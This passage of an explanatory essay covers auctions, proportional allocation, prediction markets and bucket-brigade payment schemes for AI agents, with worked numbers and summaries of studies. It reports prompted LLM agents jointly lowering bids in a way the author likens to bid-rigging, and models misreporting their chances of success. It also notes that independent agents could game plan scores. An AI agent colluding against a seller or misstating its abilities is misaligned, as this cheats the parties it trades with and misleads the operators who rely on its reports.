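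An AI agent in a well-designed double auction doesn't need a clever bidding strategy for the goods to reach roughly the right buyers. It does need to know what the goods are worth to it to avoid trading at a loss, and an agent bidding for a task can easily misjudge this. Cliff and Bruten showed in *Zero is Not Enough* that the average price among random traders can be well off the clearing price when supply and demand are asymmetric. Random bidding is also unlikely to last if agents keep what they earn. Wright and Wellman found in *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions* that a program trained by trial and error could profit by departing from simple strategies of this kind.

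### Dividing a resource in proportion to bids

The Kelly mechanism, which takes its name from the mathematician Frank Kelly, doesn't need to match offers at all. Each agent i names a sum xᵢ that it will spend. If the capacity is C and the sums add up to X, then the agent receives

dᵢ = C · xᵢ / X

and the price per unit is X/C. The example of misreporting in the previous section used this rule. It takes one message from each agent, followed by one division.

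One round is enough only if agents know how much to spend before they know the price. This is true of an agent i that values dᵢ hours at wᵢ ln dᵢ, because it buys wᵢ/p hours at price p and so always spends wᵢ. Other agents may want to change their spending once they see the price, so they need several rounds.

If no agent considers its own effect on the price, the result is efficient. If they all do, some value is lost, but Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, proved that the agents still get at least three quarters of the maximum. For an example that reaches this limit, suppose there are 12 GPU-hours, which one large agent values at 2 credits each and a crowd of small agents values at 1 credit each. The maximum total value is 24, when the large agent gets all 12 hours. However, the small agents bid the price up to 1, and the large agent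 stops at 6 hours because spending more would raise the price of the hours it already has. The total is 6 × 2 + 6 × 1 = 18, or three quarters of 24.

A large population therefore does not guarantee an efficient result if one agent is much bigger than the rest. The guarantee also depends on agents knowing enough about one another to settle into an equilibrium, where no agent would gain if only it changed its bid. If they are unsure what the others want, the losses can be much larger.

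The internet shares its capacity by a similar principle. A computer sending data gradually speeds up until routers along the way signal congestion, often by dropping data, and then slows down sharply. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998), in *Rate control in communication networks*, analysed rules of this type as a market in which the congestion signal is the price. In one version, a sender changes its rate x in proportion to

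w − x · p

where w is its willingness to pay and p is the congestion price along its route. The rate stops changing when x = w/p, the same amount that an agent with weight w bought in the previous section. Kelly and colleagues proved that the whole network settles at an optimum of this kind, without any sender knowing how many others there are. ICIR's *Global Optimization with End-to-End Congestion*, a page from an internet research centre, points out the similarity between these rules and TCP, the protocol that regulates much of the internet's traffic.

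Senders' software on the internet slows down in response to this price because its programmers wrote it that way, not because the senders pay it. A developer who controls every agent could also use prices as signals that the agents are programmed to follow, but agents with different owners would need a reason to comply.

Language models don't necessarily bid as the theory assumes. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents running on Google's Gemini Pro divide a resource by the Kelly rule. In a game with two agents that each valued the whole resource at 2 credits, self-interested bidders would offer 0.5 each and make a profit of 0.5. Agents told to maximise their profit for the current round settled on such bids. In another prompt, the researchers explained that if all agents cut their bids by the same factor, they would get the same shares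 for less money. They also suggested that the agents signal their willingness to cooperate and punish rivals who exploited it. Agents given this prompt cut their bids together over ten rounds, in one case to 0.1 and 0.2 by the second round.

Yao and colleagues describe this as cooperation, which it is for the bidders, but for the seller it looks more like bid-rigging. If both agents bid 0.1, each still gets half the resource, but the price drops from 1 credit to 0.2. Anyone using that price to judge scarcity would conclude that the resource had become plentiful. The prompt came close to telling the agents to collude, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would do it unprompted. In larger groups where agents saw only the total of all bids, they behaved erratically and never reached the low-bid outcome. Publishing only the price might therefore make collusion harder but bidding less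 stable.

### Putting a price on a belief

Agents can also trade on whether a claim is true. Suppose they want to know whether a third of the cluster will be offline tomorrow. A share that pays 1 credit if this happens, and nothing otherwise, should have a price close to the event's probability, so about 0.9 credits if the probability is 90%. But few agents may want to trade at any given moment. An automated market maker solves this by always offering to buy or sell at a price it computes from past trades.

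The economist Robin Hanson designed a widely used formula for this, the logarithmic market scoring rule. If agents have bought q more "yes" shares than "no" shares, the price of the next "yes" share is

p = e^(q/b) / (e^(q/b) + 1)

where b determines how many shares it takes to move the price. With b = 10 and no trades yet, the price is 0.5. An agent reads the maintenance logs and concludes that the probability is 90%. It buys shares until the price reaches 0.9, which takes about 22 shares and costs 16.1 credits. On average they will pay 19.8 credits, so the agent can expect a profit of 3.7.

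Each trade takes a single order and changes the price immediately, so agents don't have to search for a partner. The procedure also gives agents a reason to read the logs. Grossman and Stiglitz showed that traders won't pay for information if prices reveal everything at once, but here the market maker pays for it, and the formula limits its loss to b ln 2, or 6.9 credits. The developer has to provide this money and choose b. A larger b increases the reward for information, but agents then have to buy more shares to correct a wrong price.

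*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to help language models reach a shared answer. One copy of a model, the market maker, gives an answer, its reasons and a probability. A second copy, the trader, writes the argument that it expects to shift this probability the most, and the market maker then revises its judgment. The exchange ends when the last three probabilities lie within 0.2 of one another, or after ten judgments. An answer therefore takes between five and nineteen model calls.

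The researchers tested this with sixteen models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families on factual and ethical questions. Average accuracy for the Qwen models rose by 6% to 10% compared with the market maker's first answer. For the GPT and Llama models, it rose by up to 5% on some tests and fell by about 1% on one. The largest open GPT model gained almost nothing or got worse.

The market maker also had several more rounds of reasoning, so some of the gain may come from those rather than from trading. The setup is closer to a structured discussion with a numerical stopping rule than to a market. Neither model has money to lose, and the trader's instructions reward it for moving the probability, whether or not the new one is more accurate. Under Hanson's rule, by contrast, a trader loses money on average if it pushes the price away from the truth.

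### What happens when nobody changes the price

Shops usually post a price and keep it until someone decides to change it. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) studied what language-model agents do with posted prices. They simulated a lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal, with 100 agents who worked, shopped and ran some of its 762 businesses. Owners could change their menu prices and the wages they paid.

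The researchers compared two-week runs with few tourists to runs with twelve times as many arrivals. Business revenue was 4.62 times as high in the busier runs, because about 1.5 times as many businesses made sales and each took in about three times as much. But total wages were only 3% higher, which could easily be chance. Owners changed about 0.3% of the 3,981 menu prices regardless of how many tourists came, as if k in the tâtonnement formula were almost zero.

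Money given directly to agents didn't circulate either. When the researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to twenty randomly chosen agents, about 97% of the money was still unspent almost two weeks later. People typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall.

Regmi and colleagues traced the failure to the businesses, where the extra revenue stopped. In each run, agents used the price-setting tool only about 18 times in some 28,000 actions. The researchers had also designed the menus to be sticky, and they couldn't separate the two causes. They didn't test whether reminding owners that they could raise wages would help. Removing the agents' memory made no detectable difference to the economy, but replacing the main model, Qwen3.8-27B, with gpt-oss-20b changed every outcome they measured. Both models are fairly small, so stronger ones might behave differently.

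In one run of 26 weeks, the ranking of agents by wealth was almost fixed after two weeks but slowly changed over the rest of the run. This run had no surge in tourists, so it doesn't show whether prices would eventually have responded to one.

The menus also gave customers no way to make a counteroffer. Smith observed a similar market in 1962, in which only sellers could quote prices, and it tended less strongly towards the clearing price. A market for AI agents would probably work better if a program adjusted prices automatically or both sides could make offers, so that prices didn't depend on an owner remembering to look at the menu.

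### Clearing times in working markets

Online advertising exchanges are among the fastest automated markets. When someone opens a web page, the exchange requests bids from programs to show an advertisement, and usually gives them about a tenth of a second to respond. It picks a winner from that single round of bids.

Electricity markets have a harder problem, because supply has to match demand across a whole grid without overloading any line. Operators in the United States and Australia compute new real-time prices every five minutes. Prices in auctions for the next day's electricity often come out an hour or more after bidding closes, partly because a program also has to work out which power plants should start up.

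These markets avoid tâtonnement's repeated questions by collecting more information at the start. A power plant submits a list of how much it would produce at different prices, and the operator's program searches for the price. In a computing cluster, each agent could send a short list, such as 6 hours at a price of 1, 4 hours at 1.5 and 3 hours at 2, and the auctioneer would add up the lists to find the price where demand meets supply. With 1,000 agents, this again takes 1,001 messages and one round. It works well for one good, but the lists become very long if the amount an agent wants of one resource depends on the prices of several others.

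Language models are too slow to bid directly in an advertising auction. In a market that clears several times a second, an agent would have to leave the bidding to a small program and update the program's instructions from time to time. The market would then be as fast as the programs, but each bid would reflect what the agent knew when it last updated those instructions.

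## Auctions for tasks, and whether AI agents know what to bid

An agent that bids for a task has to judge whether it can do the task and what the attempt will cost. Programs have bid for work since about 1980, but mostly for jobs whose cost was fairly easy to estimate. A language-model agent may not know whether it can fix a software bug until it has tried.

### Early markets for programs

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Reid Smith, 1980) describes a bidding system for networks of computers that work on one large problem. When a computer has a task to hand out, it broadcasts a short description of the task, the conditions bidders must meet and a deadline. Idle computers compare the announcements they received and bid on the one that suits them best. The winner can split its task and hand out the parts in the same way.

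In Reid Smith's main example, a simulated network mapped vehicle traffic. Processing computers chose sensors spread over their whole area, while each sensor chose a processor close by. A bid listed the sensor's position and type but no price. Smith doubted that computers could rank tasks by a single number, because importance may differ between computers and have more than one dimension. To save messages, busy computers didn't bid, losing bidders got no reply, and a computer could skip the bidding if it had already identified the right contractor. Smith recommended the protocol for large, fairly independent tasks, since handing out small ones could take more effort than it saved.

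In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) added prices. They proposed "agoric" systems, named after the Greek word for a marketplace, in which pieces of software charge one another for processor time, storage and services. Each piece passes its costs on to whatever it works for, so the user pays for everything a request consumed. Nobody had built such a system, they suggested, because in small systems the overhead of accounting and negotiation outweighs the benefits, and programmers had so far found other ways to manage larger ones.

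A few years later, researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto did build a market. Their system, *Spawn* (Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues, 1992), sold time on idle workstations in sealed-bid second-price auctions, often a minute at a time. Each user's program received a steady income and ran on more machines when time was cheap and fewer when it was expensive. The machines did about 10% less work than they could have done without the system. In a simulated network of 36 machines, three programs with incomes in the ratio 10:5:1 got machine time in the ratio 12.1:4.7:1. When a newcomer doubled the total income on a network of six real machines, the price settled at twice its old level within a few auctions.

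In a single auction, however, the price was erratic. With three bidders whose incomes were $1, $2 and $3 per auction, it swung between $3 and $8 because bidders saved up until they won. It averaged $6, their combined income. Waldspurger and colleagues therefore suggested dropping the auction and dividing each machine's time in proportion to income, which is the Kelly rule with each agent's spending fixed in advance.

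Wellman (1993), in *A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems*, used a market to plan cargo shipments. His programs traded cargo capacity on the routes between four locations, where two shippers each had to move ten units. When the shippers split the cost of a congested route in proportion to their use of it, neither paid for the congestion it caused the other, and the total cost was 1,143. He then added programs that owned the routes and charged for this congestion. With these programs, the market reached the cheapest plan, which cost 1,136. The cargo movements were within 10% of that plan's after 36 rounds of bidding and within 1% after 72.

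The saving was 0.6%, and an algorithm from 1977 already solved the same problem without prices. Wellman hoped a market would be easier to extend, since a programmer could add new kinds of traders without redesigning the whole system. He conceded that a custom algorithm might well outperform the market for any given extension.

Markets of this kind never became common. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues (2005), in *Why markets could (but don't currently) solve resource allocation problems in systems*, observed that the idea had not caught on, although new projects kept appearing every few years. Computing clusters often rely on one central "head node" that receives all the jobs and hands them out. TU Delft's *Scheduling Architectures for Distributed Systems* gives Kubernetes, a widely used cluster manager, as a modern example.

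When one owner runs everything, a central scheduler is usually simpler. The owner can set priorities directly, and programs working for the same owner have little reason to exaggerate their needs. Money only circulates among the owner's programs, so a market is worth its overhead only if prices contain information the scheduler doesn't have.

### What an agent knows that its operator doesn't

Hayek's argument for prices assumes that knowledge is dispersed. If 1,000 agents are copies of one model and all read the same task description, they will give much the same estimate of their chances of success, so the operator could ask just one. But an agent that has spent an hour working on the payment code of a large program can probably fix a bug there with less work than a copy that would have to read the code first.

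Fradkin and Krishnan considered the objection that a few well-known models have little private knowledge to trade on. One of their two answers is that nobody can fully predict from a model's design whether it will succeed at a particular task or how many tokens it will need. That may be true, but it shows only that the operator lacks this information, and the agent may lack it too.

Their other answer is that an agent includes not just a model but also tools, a computer environment and its operator's data, which a buyer can't inspect when the agent belongs to someone else. This is a good argument for markets between companies. Within one company, a scheduler could work from short summaries of what each agent has been doing. A market would then have to use fewer resources than writing and reading those summaries.

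### What self-knowledge is worth

Fradkin and Krishnan used a model with two agents to show how bidding can help. One agent is cheap, and the other is more capable but more expensive. The buyer knows only how often each succeeds on tasks of a given difficulty, but each agent can tell before bidding whether it can do the particular task. The buyer pays only for success, so an agent bids only if it knows it will succeed. It can then bid its cost, so the cheapest agent that can do the task wins.

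Suppose a task is worth 10 credits. A cheap agent costs 1 credit and succeeds half the time, a better agent costs 4 credits and succeeds 80% of the time, and their successes are independent.

| Rule | Chance of success | Average cost | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the cheap agent | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| Always use the better agent | 80% | 4 | 4 |
| Run both at once | 90% | 5 | 4 |
| Market | 90% | 2.1 | 6.9 |
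| Try the cheap agent, then the better one if it fails | 90% | 3 | 6 |

With these numbers, the three rules at the top all produce 4 credits, and the market produces 6.9. Fradkin and Krishnan proved that the market is never worse than any of the rules, as long as the task is worth more than either agent costs. It is strictly better whenever a rule might pick the wrong agent, pay both when one would be enough, or pay for a hopeless attempt.

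The proof doesn't cover the rule in the last row, trying the agents in turn, which requires no self-knowledge. This rule produces 6 credits, so it captures most of the market's advantage. It takes longer when the cheap agent fails, and the buyer must be able to recognise a failure, for instance by running tests on the code. The market's remaining advantage of 0.9 credits comes from avoiding failed attempts. If judging the task in advance costs each agent more than 0.45 credits, trying the agents in turn is better.

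The market also depends on the cheap agent correctly predicting whether it can do the task. If it always predicts success, it wins every time, and the result falls to 4 credits.

### What models predict and what they do

MarketBench tests whether models have this kind of self-knowledge. Fradkin and Krishnan tested six models released in late 2025 on 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bugs in open-source Python programs. Before any attempt, they gave each model the problem and the commands that would test its solution, and asked it to estimate its chance of success in one attempt and the tokens it would use. The last column of the table gives the share of simulated auctions that each model won with bids based on these estimates.

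| Model | Stated chance of success | Pass rate | Tokens forecast | Tokens used | Auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 | 29.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 | 5.3% |
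| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 | 21.6% |

The six models' pass rates were between 75% and 81%, but their stated chances of success ranged from 61% to 93%. So their calibration, or how closely stated chances match actual success rates, was poor. All six also underestimated their token use, and Gemini used about 31 times its forecast.

Part of the error may come from the question put to the models. The pass rates are from runs in which models could execute code, see test results and revise their work over many turns. A prediction based on a single unaided attempt would have understated both the model's chance of passing and its token use.

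In the simulated auctions, a model that won a task received its payment only if it succeeded, and owed a penalty of $2 if it failed. With a probability of success p, it breaks even on a bid b when

p × b = cost + penalty × (1 − p)

which gives

b = (cost + penalty × (1 − p)) / p

If an attempt costs $0.10, the break-even bid is $0.26 at Gemini's average stated chance of passing (92.9%) and $1.32 at GPT-5.2's (63.2%). But the two models passed the same number of tasks, and at their actual pass rate of 80.6% both should have bid about $0.61.

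Each model bid alone against a price limit drawn at random between $0 and $1, so a bid of $1.32 could never win. In this setting, underconfidence lost bidders far more money than overconfidence. GPT-5.2 won only on tasks where it was more confident than usual, and earned $0.006 per task, compared with the $0.385 it would have earned if it had known exactly which tasks it could solve. Gemini won most of its auctions and earned $0.303 out of a possible $0.391.

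Errors in forecasting tokens had a smaller effect on the bids, because the penalty was large compared with the cost of an attempt. If a model with an 80.6% chance of success expects to spend $0.01 instead of $0.10, its bid drops only from $0.61 to $0.49. Without a penalty, the bid would be the cost divided by that chance, so a tenfold error in the cost would cause a tenfold error in the bid.

A model that states an 80% chance of success for every task and passes 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its bids don't help the buyer decide which tasks to give it. Fradkin and Krishnan therefore compared each model's forecasts with a constant forecast equal to its pass rate. They used the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). Only the two Claude models beat the constant forecast, Opus by 6% and Sonnet by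 2%. GPT-5-mini did 30% worse than the constant forecast.

Fradkin and Krishnan then gave each model a short summary of its record on the other tasks, including its pass rate and how far its confidence had been off. The average stated chance of success rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual 79.0%. But the forecasts were still 2% worse overall than the constant one, and the average simulated profit hardly changed, from $0.085 to $0.082 per task. The summary corrected the models' general level of confidence but gave them little information about which tasks they would fail. The operator already has these records, so it would learn little from bids of this quality.

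### A market against a central router

Fradkin and Krishnan also had the six models compete for real work on 50 of the tasks. For each task, every model named a price and a probability of success, and the operator computed a score:

p × (value of task − price) − (1 − p) × penalty − expected cost

The model with the highest score got one attempt. If it failed, a different model could try. The operator paid for the computing, so the system was closer to a scheduler that collects bids than to a market between independent firms.

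| Arrangement | Tasks solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone, with two attempts | 24 |
| Market, first run | 29 |
| Market, second run | 23 |
| Central router | 27 |
| Market in which bidders knew their track records | 28 |

In its first run, the market solved five more tasks than GPT-5.2 alone. It used 5.82 million tokens, compared with 4.37 million for GPT-5.2, which is about 10% more per solved task. This was partly because several models read each task before work on it began.

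The market's lead, though, could have come from having six different models to draw on rather than from the bidding. To test this, Fradkin and Krishnan kept the same six workers and replaced the bidding with a central router, a single call to GPT-5.2-pro that read the tasks and assigned the workers. The router solved 27 tasks, and the market, run again under matching conditions, solved 23. The market declined mainly because Gemini bid aggressively, won more often and then did poorly. Gemini's overconfidence had earned it a profit in the simulation, but here it kept better workers from getting tasks.

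This experiment is too small to show which method is better. Two runs of the same market differed by six tasks, which is more than the router's lead of four. In the comparison with GPT-5.2 alone, exactly one of the two systems succeeded on 17 of the 50 tasks. At that rate of disagreement, by a standard calculation, it would take about 400 tasks to reliably detect a true difference of 8 percentage points. The router could also see summaries of each worker's reputation, so the fairest comparison may be with the market whose bidders knew their own track records. The difference in that comparison was one task.

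The working environment mattered more than the choice between market and router. GPT-5.2 solved 24 tasks when it had to submit each patch without running any code, and 37 when it had a shell and test results. On average, it gave itself a 63% chance of success, which would be too high when it couldn't run code and too low when it could. An agent that moves between employers would have to learn what it can do with each one's tools.

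The models are also about a year old, and newer ones solve many more tasks of this kind. When every model can do a task, the buyer can choose the cheapest, and self-assessment hardly matters. It still matters on harder tasks, where newer models may assess themselves more or less accurately than these six did.

### Scoring bids on more than price

If bidders misjudge themselves, the buyer can correct for it with a scoring auction, where the best combination of price and quality wins. Governments do this when they choose a builder partly on reliability. Fradkin and Krishnan suggest basing an AI agent's quality score on how accurate its past forecasts were, how well it did on similar tasks, and how often an outside checker accepted its work.

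Suppose a success is worth $3 to the buyer and a failure costs it $2. Agent A asks $0.26 and says it is 93% sure, but has succeeded at only half of its similar tasks. Agent B asks $0.60 and has succeeded at 90% of them. If the buyer puts these records in place of the stated chances, the expected gain is

- A: 0.5 × (3 − 0.26) − 0.5 × 2 = $0.37
- B: 0.9 × (3 − 0.60) − 0.1 × 2 = $1.96

B wins although it charges more than twice as much. If the buyer had believed A, it would have expected to gain $2.41 and chosen A.

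The more a buyer relies on agents' records, the more the auction resembles a central router, because the buyer supplies most of the information. Bids then matter only for what the records leave out, such as whether an agent has already read the relevant files. Records are easy to collect for a popular model, because all its copies contribute to them. A new model has no record, so a buyer would have to give it some work on trust.

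Many agents can also solve more tasks by using more tokens. GPT-5.2 solved 24 of the same 50 tasks in one run and 35 in another, where it ran through OpenAI's Codex software with twice the time limit. The Codex run used 321 million tokens, about 74 times as many as the other. Fradkin and Krishnan therefore propose that agents bid a schedule instead of a single price. An agent might offer a 50% chance of success for 100,000 tokens and a 70% chance for several million, and the buyer would choose the level that suits the task. An agent that can't forecast one probability of success will presumably struggle to forecast several.

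### Bidding with a plan

Another way to deal with poor self-assessment is to ask agents how they would do the task and let others judge their chances of success. Alazraki, Shen and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), using four sizes of the open model Qwen3, from 4 to 32 billion parameters. The largest cost about seven times as much per token as the smallest.

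Each agent submits a short plan. The system estimates the agent's cost from the length of the plan and its price per token, since longer plans tend to lead to longer and less reliable work. It estimates the plan's value from a statistical measure of how much information the text contains and from the scores of 0 to 5 that all four agents give every plan, including their own. The plan with the lowest cost minus value wins. Agents cheaper than the winner may then revise their plans after seeing winning and losing plans for similar past tasks.

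The researchers used search and coding tasks that take people between a few seconds and an hour. The smallest agent did almost as well as the largest on the easiest tasks, but its success rate on the hardest was only about a fifth of the largest agent's, so choosing the right agent for each task could save a lot. With the auction, the group solved 67.3% of the search tasks, compared with 63.8% for the largest agent alone, and 61.1% of the coding tasks, compared with 58.4%. The auction also gave the largest agent 52% less work and reduced the cost by 35%. The researchers measured cost as the average price per token, so the saving per task also depends on how many tokens each agent used. Running the auction took less than 1% of the computing.

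Four routers that didn't use plans did worse. Three chose an agent from the task description alone, and none of them beat the largest agent's overall success rate. The fourth, FrugalGPT, ran one agent after another until a checking program accepted an answer, much like the last rule in the two-agent example. This method works well only when failures are easy to recognise. FrugalGPT solved 50.4% of coding tasks and cost more per token than the largest agent alone, because the checker often failed to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

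Fradkin and Krishnan don't count this system as a true market, because the agents never price their own expected success and cost. It also relies on one owner controlling all the agents, since an independent agent could write a shorter plan to look cheaper and give its rivals low marks. The revisions have a similar weakness, because agents learn from plans that won auctions, whether or not those plans solved the task. This did no visible harm in the experiment, where revising raised the success rate by about one percentage point.

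Judging would also take a lot of computation in a large population. Four agents marking four plans make 16 judgments, but 1,000 agents marking 1,000 plans would make a million. A small jury would avoid this, although Alazraki and colleagues found that results got worse when they removed judges. A large market could first use track records to pick a few candidates, then ask only those for plans.

### Matching agents without prices

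Some tasks can be assigned without money bids. In deferred acceptance, a procedure that some cities use to assign school places, each agent applies for its favourite task. Each task's owner keeps the best applicant so far and rejects the others, who then apply for their next choice. This continues until every agent either has a task or has no tasks left to apply for. The result is stable, meaning that no agent and task owner would both prefer each other to the partners they got.

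*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared several matching procedures with free negotiation among language-model agents in simulated markets for jobs, high-school places and nursery places. The procedures generally produced more stable and more efficient matches than negotiation. The agents also stated their true preferences much more often than people had in similar experiments.

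However, the agents' honesty didn't closely follow the theory. Honesty is always a participant's best choice in top trading cycles, a procedure in which participants swap places in rings. Yet it didn't always get more honest answers than a modified form of deferred acceptance in which participants can gain by lying. The agents may have been honest out of habit, or because of how the instructions described the procedure, rather than because they had worked out that honesty was in their interest.

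Strategic lying can't explain the poor results in MarketBench, because the program computed each bid directly from the model's own estimates. GPT-5.2 lost tasks it could have done because it underestimated its own ability, and an auction that rewards honesty would not have corrected that. Honest agents would still make auctions easier to run, since a second-price auction gives the right result only if bidders state their true values.

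## Payments between agents as a way to learn who is useful

A buyer can use agents' track records to correct bad bids, but only if it knows what each agent achieved. This is hard to tell when several agents work on a task in turn. Suppose one agent plans a software repair, a second writes the code, a third submits it, and the tests pass. The operator can see that the group succeeded, but not whether the plan helped.

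Computer scientists use the term credit assignment for this problem of working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later success. Grefenstette (1988) observed in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms* that it arises when a program takes many steps between one reward and the next. A supervisor could read all the work and grade each step, but this takes time and good judgment. If the agents pay one another for their work, useful agents can accumulate money and useless ones can run out of it without anyone grading them.

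### The bucket brigade

In 1985 the computer scientist John Holland described a payment rule called the bucket brigade. Agents bid for the right to take the next step in a task. The winner pays its bid to the agent that took the previous step, and the agent that takes the final step receives the reward for the task.

Say three agents win with bids of 3, 5 and 8 credits, and the finished task earns 10. The first agent has no predecessor, so it pays the operator ("the house").

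| | Pays | Receives if the task succeeds | Net if it succeeds | Net if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 3 | 5 | +2 | +2 |
| Agent 2 | 5 | 8 | +3 | +3 |
| Agent 3 | 8 | 10 | +2 | −8 |
| House | – | 3 | +3 | +3 |

Agents 1 and 2 make a profit even though neither receives any of the reward directly. Agent 1 earns money because it left the task in a state that agent 2 was willing to pay for.

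If the last step fails, agent 3 bears the whole loss. To break even, it must succeed 80% of the time, because 0.8 × 10 = 8. Bearing the loss is fair if agent 3 caused the failure, but agent 2 may have handed over bad code. Agent 3 can protect itself only if it recognises bad work before it bids.

The loss can eventually reach the earlier agents. Suppose agent 3 goes bankrupt and the next agent to take the last step bids only 4. Agent 2 still pays 5, so it loses 1 credit each time. If agent 2 then goes bankrupt and its successor bids less than 3, agent 1 starts to lose money. Losses move back one agent at a time, so in a long chain they may take many attempts to reach the agent that caused the problem.

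Holland's agents were simple rules that posted a message whenever certain other messages were present. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber describe two weaknesses of his system in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*. Money could appear out of nothing, and some agents could profit from actions that didn't help the system as a whole. The second weakness arose partly because many rules were active at once and usually shared the reward. If two useful agents would otherwise split 10 credits equally, a useless third agent can collect 3.33 just by being active when the reward arrives.

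### Baum's Hayek machine

Eric Baum, a researcher at the electronics company NEC, tried to fix these problems with a system he named after Hayek. In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), he listed three effects he wanted its prices to have. The price of using an agent should come to estimate the future reward from using it, the agent with the highest estimate should act next, and a new agent should be able to enter only if it would do better than its direct competitors.

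*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) gives the fullest account. Its agents were short computer programs that began as random code. In each auction, every agent simulated what its program would do and estimated the value of the result. It bid this estimate, or all its money if it had less. The winner bought the "world", which gave it the sole right to act on the problem, collect any reward and sell the world to the next winner. Rich agents created altered copies of themselves, gave them starting money and took a share of their profits. Each agent paid a small tax on the computing it used.

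Baum and Durdanovic insisted on three rules: everything belongs to some agent, all trades are voluntary, and whatever one agent pays, another receives. Under these rules, the only new money is the reward for the task. If a newcomer makes a profit without increasing the total reward, another agent must have lost money by trading with it. An agent that accepts only profitable trades would have refused, and one that keeps accepting losses goes broke. In the long run, agents can make money only by helping to increase the total reward.

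The system kept trades voluntary by letting the owner of the world bid in the next auction. An owner could keep the world by outbidding the other agents, which would cost it nothing because it would be paying itself.

The main test was a puzzle with four stacks of coloured blocks. The agents had to copy the first stack by moving blocks one at a time among the other three, and then declare that they had finished. They earned a reward only if the copy was complete. In the best run, the system solved almost 90% of puzzles with stacks 200 blocks high, with hundreds of agents acting in sequence. The other learning methods that Baum and Durdanovic tried solved puzzles with stacks of eight blocks at most.

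The agents had specialised without being told to. A few "cleaners" removed wrong blocks, about a thousand "stackers" each tried a different way to add the right ones, and "closers" declared the puzzle finished. However, the researchers had given the agents a function that counted the correct blocks. Without it, the system reached about 50 blocks.

It was less successful on other puzzles. It learned to solve about half of a scrambled Rubik's cube and then stopped improving, because the next useful sequence of moves was too long to find by random changes. It also solved 15 of the 40 puzzles in Rush Hour, a game about moving cars out of a traffic jam, but never more than nine in the same run. In one of these puzzles, the winning bids were 6.7, 7.4, 9.2, 13.7 and 13.9, and the reward was 13. The first three agents made a profit, but the last agent, which won the final two auctions, bid slightly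 too much and lost 0.7.

Baum and Durdanovic also tested breaking their own rules by choosing each winner at random, with higher bidders more likely to win. The system then never solved stacks of more than six blocks. When programming errors let agents create money, the agents learned to exploit the errors and stopped cooperating on the puzzles. Taxes that were too high left a population of essentially random agents.

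The results were hard to reproduce. Kwee and colleagues rebuilt a later version of the Hayek machine, with some simplifications, and found that it needed careful tuning. When the researchers put in five agents known to solve the block puzzle, the system reached stacks of 30 blocks. But when it had to discover its own agents, it stalled at about five. Even adding unaltered copies of the five good agents slowed the system down, probably because newcomers always won the auctions and disrupted a team that already worked.

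### Economy of Minds

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, revived Baum's design for language models. All the agents in a population run on the same model and differ only in their prompts, the written instructions that describe when each agent should act and how. A task then proceeds as follows:

1. Every agent reads the current state of the work and decides whether it should act. This is its wake-up test.
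2. Among the agents that answer yes, the one with the highest bid wins and takes the next step.
3. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner, or to the house if it is the first.
4. The cycle repeats until the task ends, and the last agent to act receives the reward.

Agents pay rent at regular intervals, so an agent that is never useful slowly runs out of money. Between tasks, the system removes bankrupt agents and adds new ones, either by slightly changing the richest agent's prompt or by trying to correct the prompt of an agent that failed. Qi and colleagues call these methods exploitation and exploration.

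The first time a newcomer wakes up, the system sets its bid slightly above the highest rival bid at that step, so it is certain to win once. The bid never changes after that. In the chain with bids of 3, 5 and 8, a newcomer for the last step might enter at 8.5. If it succeeds, it earns 1.5, and agent 2's profit rises from 3 to 3.5. The newcomer's descendants may enter at 9 and 9.5. An agent that bids more than 10 will lose money even if it always succeeds, so bids at this step should settle just below 10.

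Qi and colleagues proved that the highest surviving bid approaches the value of the best available agent. Their proof assumes that the same situation keeps recurring, that its average payoff stays the same, and that the system has some chance of creating a nearly ideal agent whenever bids are too low. Real training runs are short. The financial agents, for example, had only 30 practice tasks.

The researchers also tried letting the language model choose its own bids, but fixed bids worked better. With fixed bids, agents don't have to forecast their chances of success, which the models in MarketBench did poorly. Agents still have to assess themselves in the wake-up test, but they only have to give a yes-or-no answer.

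The system doesn't follow all of Baum's rules. New agents receive starting money, and the published procedure doesn't take it from a parent. A newcomer that overbids therefore passes outside money to the agent before it, even if that agent did nothing useful. As a partial safeguard, if an agent goes bankrupt during a practice task, the system restores the other agents' balances and repeats the task without the bankrupt agent.

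Payments take place only during training. For the tests, Qi and colleagues froze the population and its bids. The bids then became a fixed ranking, and the highest-ranked agent that woke up took the next step. Unlike the price of tin in Hayek's example, these bids can't respond to a new shortage unless training resumes.

### What the economy learned to do

Qi and colleagues tested the system on five kinds of task, usually with agents that could each do only part of the job:

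- **Mathematics:** competition problems, with separate agents to plan, carry out and check each step. They used small models from 2024, and each agent could write only 64 to 256 tokens at a time.
- **Finance:** questions about company filings, with one search or reading tool per agent.
- **Science:** open-ended research questions, with agents that recalled background knowledge, planned, calculated and checked.
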